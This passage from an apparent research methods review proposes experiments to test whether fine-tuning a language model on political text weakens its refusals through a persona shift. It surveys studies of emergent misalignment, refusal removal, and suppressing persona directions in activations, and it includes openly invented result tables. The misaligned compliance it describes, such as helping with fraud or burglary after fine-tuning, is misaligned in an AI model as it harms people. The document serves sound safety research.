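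Averages over many questions can also hide these effects. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments with flawed code, the overall rate of misaligned answers under the code-like format rose with the share of flawed code. But on some individual questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, a pattern that held across six seeds at the relevant shares. A crossed experiment should therefore report hazard compliance for each kind of hazard and each context, as well as the overall figure.

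## Results that would show persona-level coupling

Suppose a copy of the model trained on right-leaning economics becomes more willing to help with bank fraud, which its training text never mentioned. A change of persona could explain this, but so could several more ordinary causes. To tell them apart, researchers have to predict before training how each cause would affect the other copies in the grid.

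### The persona account and the sceptical account

The persona account begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to continue text by very many authors. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, summarise one version, the persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic. On this view, a model learns to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Fine-tuning can then shift the Assistant towards a character that fits the new examples better. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely than a competent helper to write insecure code without a warning, so a model trained on such code starts to behave like that character on other subjects too.

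*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), suggests why training would have this effect. Fine-tuning makes the answers in the dataset more probable. If the model can already represent a character who would give such answers, strengthening that character is one way to make them more probable, and it also strengthens the character's other habits. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, describes the same process as inference, in which bad advice in one field is evidence about who is writing, and the resulting picture of the writer affects the model's answers on every subject.

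This reasoning depends on traits that go together in real authors. Authors who want lower taxes often want longer prison sentences as well, which could explain why Graham and colleagues' economics answers shifted a model's views on criminal justice. Support for lower taxes has no such obvious connection with malware. The persona account therefore implies that ordinary conservative or socialist text will weaken refusals only if the model has learnt to associate those politics with a willingness to help people do harm.

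On the sceptical account, fine-tuning wears down refusals or teaches surface habits, and neither requires a change of character. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, attribute one version to Giordani (2025), who sees emergent misalignment as earlier misalignment that returns once fine-tuning has eroded the safety training. Nadaf describes a related view, in which training for a narrow task also changes unrelated behaviour as a by-product, because the same parts of the model govern both. Separately, a model that has learnt the surface habit of answering every political question firmly may also answer harmful requests more readily, whatever its politics.

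The best-known evidence for the persona account is the finding that training on insecure code has little effect when the user asks for the code for a good reason, such as teaching. But Nadaf could not reproduce this contrast in the behaviour of Qwen2.5-14B. Copies trained on the plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for copies trained on the educational version. Researchers still disagree about the two accounts even for emergent misalignment, where they have far more data than they do for politics.

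### What each account predicts

A little algebra shows which comparisons can separate the accounts. Let h be the change from the starting model in the log-odds of complying with distant hazards, the ones unrelated to the ideological text. With refusals intact, and assuming that the separate influences simply add up, the neutral, balanced, left-leaning and right-leaning copies have

h(N0) = w

h(B0) = w + b

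h(L0) = w + f + p(left)

h(R0) = w + f + p(right)

Here w is the wear from any fine-tuning, b is the effect of the balanced style, and f is the effect of learning to answer firmly. The terms p(left) and p(right) are the effects of the characters that the two texts imply. Both are zero on the sceptical account, and at least one is nonzero on the persona account.

Subtracting the left-leaning copy from the right-leaning one gives

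h(R0) − h(L0) = p(right) − p(left)

Wear and firmness cancel, provided that the two texts are equally firm and equally unfamiliar to the starting model. This is the cleanest comparison in the grid, but it misses any effect that the two characters share. The comparison with balanced text does include shared effects:

[h(L0) + h(R0)] / 2 − h(B0) = f − b + [p(left) + p(right)] / 2

It also includes firmness (f), and b may be negative if the balanced text taught the model to hedge. Researchers could address this by adding a cell in which they train a copy on firm answers to non-political questions of judgement. That copy's change is w + f, so subtracting it from the left-leaning copy's change leaves p(left).

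The table below shows the main patterns. The percentages are invented and assume a starting model that complies with 2% of harmful requests. They refer to distant hazards with refusals intact unless otherwise noted.

| Pattern | Neutral | Balanced | Left | Right | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All copies rise equally | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Fine-tuning itself |
| Left and right rise equally, and more than balanced | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | Opinionated answering, or hidden refusal removal |
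| Left and right rise further on close hazards only | 5 close, 5 distant | 5 close, 5 distant | 12 close, 5 distant | 12 close, 5 distant | The content has spread by topic |
| One side rises further | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | That side's position, or its tone, unfamiliarity or formerly refused questions |
| A gap appears only after refusal removal | 5 intact, 60 removed | 5 intact, 60 removed | 5 intact, 75 removed | 5 intact, 75 removed | Fuller answers, or a persona effect that intact refusals had hidden |
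| Expressed values shift but compliance doesn't | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | No coupling at this strength, if the margins of error are small |
| Each side moves as its character implies | 5 | 5 | 3 | 9 | Persona-level coupling, if the result passes further checks |

The second pattern is the easiest to misread as an effect of ideology, because only the partisan copies show it. Training on political answers would produce the same pattern if it accidentally removed refusals, which the tests on harmless requests described earlier can reveal. Both political characters could instead be more willing to do harm, but to support that explanation, results from the extra cell with firm non-political answers would have to show that firmness alone doesn't produce the pattern.

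The gap that appears only after refusal removal is harder to interpret. The persona account could explain it if ideological text made the model willing to help but its trained refusals held until other data removed them. This fits poorly with Zhong and Li's experiment, in which pushing a model towards a compliant persona was enough to suppress refusals. More simply, the partisan copies may have learnt to answer more fully, so they give real help where the neutral copy gives a partial answer. If ideological text had brought the model closer to complying, it should have some effect on borderline requests, which the starting model refuses only some of the time.

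### Predicting the character in advance

Researchers can find a character to fit almost any result after the fact. If training on right-leaning text changed a model's willingness to help with fraud, they could attribute an increase to a ruthless businessman persona and a decrease to a stern judge persona. So they need to write down their predictions before they test any fine-tuned copy.

One way to test for persona-level coupling is to show people a sample of the training answers and ask whether the writer would be more or less likely than most people to help with each kind of distant hazard. The raters shouldn't know how any of the models behaved. Researchers then register the average predictions and check whether the observed changes in the models follow them across hazards.

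In the invented example below, one text argues for obeying authority even when it is wrong, and the other argues for breaking unjust rules. Neither text mentions forgery, burglary or chemicals. Raters expect the first writer to be less willing than most people to help with forgery and burglary, and the second to be more willing. They expect both to refuse help with chemical weapons.

| Hazard compliance (%) | Neutral | Pro-authority | Anti-authority |
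|---|---|---|---|
| Forged documents | 20 | 12 | 31 |
| Burglary | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Chemical weapons | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Drops in compliance in the pro-authority column are the most informative results in the table. Wear and lost reticence both raise compliance, so neither readily explains why a pro-authority copy would comply less than a neutral copy with the same amount of training. A drop can only show up if the neutral copy complies fairly often, so this test should use borderline requests or the cells with refusal-removing data.

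Compliance with harmful requests could also fall without persona-level coupling. Text that defends authority might contain more remarks such as "that would be wrong", and a model could repeat them when it gets a harmful request. Researchers should therefore match the two texts on the number of moral remarks and on how often the starting model refuses their questions.

The effect should also survive a change of tone. The extreme answers of Graham and colleagues' right-leaning copy nearly vanished when the tone changed. If an effect on hazard compliance also disappeared, it might still have come from a persona, but that persona would be a cold academic and have little to do with politics. Finally, the whole pattern has to recur with new seeds and text samples, because some links between values and harms will arise by chance.

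For mainstream political text, raters may well predict no difference, because most social democrats and most conservatives would refuse to help with a burglary. A null result would then be consistent with both accounts, and researchers would learn only that this kind of text is safe to use. To test the persona account, they need at least one pair of texts for which the raters expect clear differences.

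Researchers also need to know that the experiment could have detected coupling. One check is to train another copy of the model on harmful medical advice, which is known to cause emergent misalignment, and a control copy on good advice. If the harmful advice doesn't increase compliance with hazardous requests on unrelated topics, the tests may be too insensitive, or this kind of persona change may not affect refusals. Either way, a null result for political training would be weaker evidence against coupling.

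### Testing the link in reverse

If expressed values and hazard compliance both depend on persona, removing refusals may also change values. Researchers can measure this change as N1 − N0 on political questions that no copy of the model refuses. To select the questions, they can ask the starting model each one 20 times and keep only those it always answers clearly. If any copy refuses one of these questions after training, they should drop that question for every copy. This avoids the ambiguity of Ko's results on 1989, but researchers still need pairs of opposite statements in case the model has become more agreeable.

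Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that never had safety training. OpenAI had filtered refusals out of its training data, then trained it to answer every request. On 44 questions designed to draw out malicious answers, it scored 7% for misalignment. Most of this came from a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users, and the model showed no general malice. When the researchers fine-tuned this model and the ordinary GPT-4o on bad advice, the two became about equally misaligned. A model can therefore be willing to answer everything without having a malicious persona, which agrees with the earlier result Evans described for copies trained to accept harmful requests.

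The score measured malice and support for illegal acts, so the model's politics could have differed without changing the score. The helpful-only model also differs from ordinary GPT-4o by much more than a small fine-tuning dataset, so comparing the two can't replace N1 − N0.

A null result in the reverse test would not rule out an effect of ideology on refusals. Refusal-removing examples may simply suggest an obliging character, and obliging people hold a wide range of political views. A positive result would need checking, because the answers in the refusal-removing data may contain opinions. If they don't, and the ideological shift is larger than the one from benign control data, the result would support coupling.

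### Finding a persona direction

Tests of behaviour can't show what happened inside the model. With an open model, researchers can also measure and change its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. At each layer of Qwen2.5-32B, every token has a list of 5,120 activations. A direction is a particular pattern across that list, and researchers can find one for a persona by comparing averages:

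v = (average activations for character A) − (average activations for character B)

Dividing v by its length gives a direction d with a length of 1. For any activations a, the product a · d measures how strongly the pattern is present.

The data used to find the direction must be independent of the data used to test it. If researchers computed the direction from the difference between copies that help with fraud and copies that don't, it would track hazard compliance by construction. It might represent refusal, fraud, or almost any other difference between the two groups.

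Nadaf's method avoids this by finding the directions in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model reads the same response twice, once after the speaker is described as reckless and once after the speaker is described as careful. Only the description changes, so the difference in activations comes from it. Nadaf repeated this in four fields, including medicine and code, and found four directions in each. The four sets overlapped with each other by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.00078 for random directions. They overlapped much less with directions for writing style (0.182) and topic (0.097).

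In the crossed experiment, researchers could find a persona direction in the starting model's activations by having the model read harmless text about gardening, introduced as the work of the kind of person each ideological text implies. They would then use non-political text to measure how far each trained copy had moved along that direction. If the coupling works through this direction, copies that moved further should show larger changes in both expressed values and hazard compliance. Ideally, this would hold both between cells and among copies from the same cell, which differ only in seed.

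### Why tracking is not enough

A direction may track changes in both values and refusals without affecting either. If it shifts in all fine-tuning, it would correlate with everything else that fine-tuning changes, including weakened refusals. Or the ideological text might change values by one route and refusals by another, while the direction shifts with both.

Nadaf's results show that an indirect measure of misalignment can be misleading. The log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers rose by 128.2 after training on harmful data from four fields, but it also rose by 115.2 after training on the same amount of benign text. Yet the model trained on harmful data gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, while the one trained on benign data did so only 1.0% of the time. Without the benign control, the rise in log-probability would have seemed to explain the misalignment well.

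To test whether a direction mediates an effect, researchers suppress it and see whether the effect shrinks. They subtract the pattern from the activations at chosen layers while the model answers:

a′ = a − (a · d)d

They then repeat the test with a random direction of the same length. The next table applies this to the invented grid from earlier.

| Hazard compliance (%) | N0 | I0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
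| No suppression | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Persona direction suppressed | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Random direction suppressed | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The gap shrinks by three-quarters, and only when the persona direction is suppressed. If the two cells had instead fallen to 1% and 5%, the ideological copy would have become safer, but the gap would still be 4 points. Suppression would then have strengthened refusals in general without changing the effect of ideology. Both cells need the same treatment so that these two outcomes can be distinguished.

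The same test should measure expressed values, because coupling requires that suppressing a single direction shrink both the political gap and the gap in hazard compliance. If suppressing it returned the model's politics to normal but left the compliance gap unchanged, the two effects would have separate mechanisms. Adding the direction to the neutral copy is also worth trying, since this should shift both outcomes if they are coupled.

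A random direction is a weak control because removing it changes very little. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, it accounts on average for about 0.02% of the squared length of a model's activations. A persona direction may account for much more, and removing any heavily used direction could disrupt a model's answers. Nadaf acknowledges that the study's random controls don't match the persona directions in this respect. Directions for style or topic that are equally prominent in the activations would make a better comparison.

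### Suppression tests on emergent misalignment

The published suppression tests concern emergent misalignment, and none tested political ideology. They mainly measured the share of broadly misaligned answers, usually to open questions.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they took 1,000 that had become more active after harmful fine-tuning, then picked the ten that produced the most misalignment when added to the original model. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

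The first result is less surprising given how the researchers chose the ten features, but the second came from a further test on other copies. The feature's activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison, although the researchers had used many of the same misaligned models to rank the features.

Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase falsehoods, whereas adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did. If personas affect hazard compliance, they may therefore do so through several features, each affecting different hazards. Averaging over all harmful requests could hide these differences.

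Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, then found a direction by comparing the model's misaligned answers with its aligned ones. They also included random controls.

| Direction suppressed after training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 21.4% |
| The model's own persona direction | 9.8% |
| A random direction | about 22% |

Suppressing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code didn't remove the misalignment either. This is a stricter control than a random direction, because the code direction also came from misaligned answers. There is good evidence that something in the model's own direction contributes to its misalignment. However, the test used one training run, and the researchers derived the direction from the same behaviour they then tried to remove. When they suppressed the model's own direction at every layer, the misalignment rate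 fell to 3.1%, but the answers also became less coherent.

Nadaf's directions came from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training, so they are closer to what a crossed experiment needs. Suppressing them after training removed 36% of the misalignment (uncertainty range about 17% to 52%), while suppressing random directions removed none. Drake and Eberstadt's suppression removed a little over half. The two experiments used different models and fine-tuning methods, but one would expect a somewhat weaker effect from directions that researchers chose without looking at the outcome.

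Suppressing Nadaf's directions throughout training had a much larger effect. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, compared with 27.5% when Nadaf suppressed random directions. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data, with its score for giving such advice falling from 0.902 to zero. The suppression may have stopped the bad advice from generalising into broader misalignment, or it may have stopped the model from learning the advice at all. In the political version, a copy that never learnt its right-leaning economics would show no rise in hazard compliance, but this wouldn't be evidence that the direction mediates the effect. Researchers should therefore suppress the direction after training, once the copy has learnt its politics.

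### Wear and persona in the same copies

Drake and Eberstadt also measured wear directly. They took the difference in Qwen2.5-32B's activations before and after its developer's instruction training, and checked whether fine-tuning moved the model back along that line. A score of 1 means that a copy moved in exactly the direction of that difference, 0 that its movement was unrelated, and −1 that it moved in exactly the opposite direction. All four kinds of instruction-tuned copy scored between −0.75 and −0.80, whether they had trained on secure or insecure code.

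Copies fine-tuned on insecure code with LoRA scored +0.11 for movement along the persona direction and gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, while LoRA copies trained on secure code scored about zero. Some of this agreement follows from the method, because the persona direction came from copies trained on insecure code with LoRA, but the shift recurred across five seeds.

So fine-tuning seems to have moved all the copies back towards their state before instruction training, but only some became misaligned. This is evidence against wear as a full explanation of emergent misalignment. It is much weaker evidence about refusals, because Drake and Eberstadt scored answers to open questions, not compliance with harmful requests. Wear might make a model less likely to refuse without changing its opinions. A crossed experiment could measure movement along both directions in all four cells. If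 compliance with harmful requests followed the return towards the earlier state, and expressed values followed the persona direction, the two outcomes would have different causes even if they rose together.

### Results that depend on the fine-tuning method

The fine-tuning method can determine whether a persona effect appears. When Drake and Eberstadt trained copies of a model on insecure code, the LoRA copies gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, while the fully fine-tuned copies, in which every weight could change, did so only 0.3% of the time. The fully fine-tuned copies even moved slightly away from the persona direction. The difference held across four seeds per condition, and changing the learning rate and the number of passes through the data didn't make the fully fine-tuned copies much more misaligned.

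They suggest that full fine-tuning gives a model enough freedom to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, but that LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, so strengthening an existing persona is easier. Consistent with this, misalignment fell from 10.4% with the smallest set of added weights to 1.3% with the largest, though they trained only one model at each size.

The pattern isn't general. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time, and smaller Qwen models trained on insecure code with LoRA showed little misalignment at any size of added weights. GPT-4o also became misaligned after full fine-tuning on insecure code in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Nobody knows whether political text would behave more like the code or the medical advice. A null result with one method could therefore be positive with the other, so at least the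 cells with refusals intact should be run with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

Drake and Eberstadt's hardest result for a simple persona account to explain came from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. When they steered its activations away from the persona direction while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%. The rate rose in all three training seeds. Steering in random directions gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%. If misalignment simply increased with activation along the persona direction, steering away from it should have reduced misalignment.

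They argue that steering made the bad advice less probable, so the model had to learn a stronger version of the persona during training to produce it. Nadaf, whose experiments removed a direction, points out that this differs from pushing a model to the opposite side. Both explanations are plausible, and the large difference from random steering suggests that the direction matters in some way. But an intervention during training changes what the model learns, so its effect doesn't measure the share of a behaviour that the direction accounts for.

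### Personas that collapse

Fine-tuning might also damage a model's ability to maintain any persona. Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse. They asked models from four families to play 100 characters and rate the same 30 moral statements ten times each. They did this before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on either secure or insecure code.

The original GPT-4o chose an extreme rating, 0 or 5, for 19% of its answers. This rose to 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The answers also became less consistent. The original model never gave ratings four or more points apart for any of the 3,000 combinations of character and statement. The model trained on secure code did so for 2 combinations, and the one trained on insecure code did so for 109. After training, GPT-4o still passed a simple instruction-following test, so it hadn't just lost the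 ability to give a rating.

A switch to one evil character doesn't easily explain these results. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, the models gave low ratings to statements about care and fairness. Without any role-play, most of the insecure copies gave high ratings to every kind of statement. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different characters also varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code. At the final layer, the measure of how many directions they varied along was 10.5% lower than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the secure copy's.

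That internal result is tentative. It comes from one training run per condition, and the average difference across all layers was only about half a point. Both fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 also became badly incoherent in open conversation, scoring about 50 out of 100 compared with 98.8 for the original. An index of consistency fell by an average of 60% after benign training on secure code and 75% after training on insecure code, so general damage from fine-tuning may account for most of the instability.

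Collapse could be mistaken for coupling in a crossed experiment. Suppose a model mildly agrees with most left-leaning statements before fine-tuning, and strongly agrees with them afterwards because it has stopped using the middle of the scale. Its average score would move left even though it still takes the same sides. If the same damage weakened its refusals, its values score and hazard compliance would change together without the model having adopted a new persona.

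Asking the same questions repeatedly can help distinguish a new persona from a collapse. A model with a new persona should give much the same answer each time, and its willingness to help should differ between hazards as the raters predicted. After a collapse, answers would vary more, and the left-leaning and right-leaning copies would probably show similar changes in compliance. Researchers should therefore report how often each copy contradicts itself and how often it uses the ends of the scale, along with its average position.

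### Recognising harm and refusing it

If a persona affects refusals, it might change whether the model treats a request as harmful, or only what the model does about it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that Llama and Qwen chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Activations at the last word of a request clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the end of the formatting markers that follow it clustered mainly by whether the model would refuse. Removing those markers reduced Llama-3's refusals of harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

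Zhao and colleagues also gave the models harmless requests, each followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, while adding the refusal direction left it at no, even though that direction makes a model refuse ordinary requests. They also report that training models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harmfulness signal, in line with *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*.

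In a crossed experiment, a direction that changes refusals isn't necessarily a persona direction, because suppressing it might only affect the last step before a refusal. Researchers should check how much a proposed persona direction overlaps with the refusal and harmfulness directions, and repeat the suppression test after removing the overlap. Nadaf took a similar precaution with a direction for the model's usual assistant character, which overlapped considerably with the persona directions. Removing the overlap didn't change the result.

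Researchers can also add the question about harm to every distant request and compare the answers across the cells. Wording some versions so that "yes" means harmless cancels out any tendency to agree. If a copy still recognises the harm but refuses less often, both accounts remain possible, because weakened refusals would have this effect and so would the persona of a con artist who knows that fraud hurts people. A change in the judgement of harm would be more informative. If the right-leaning copy began to describe ordinary bank fraud as harmless, and the neutral, balanced and left-leaning copies did not, a loss of refusals alone could not explain it.
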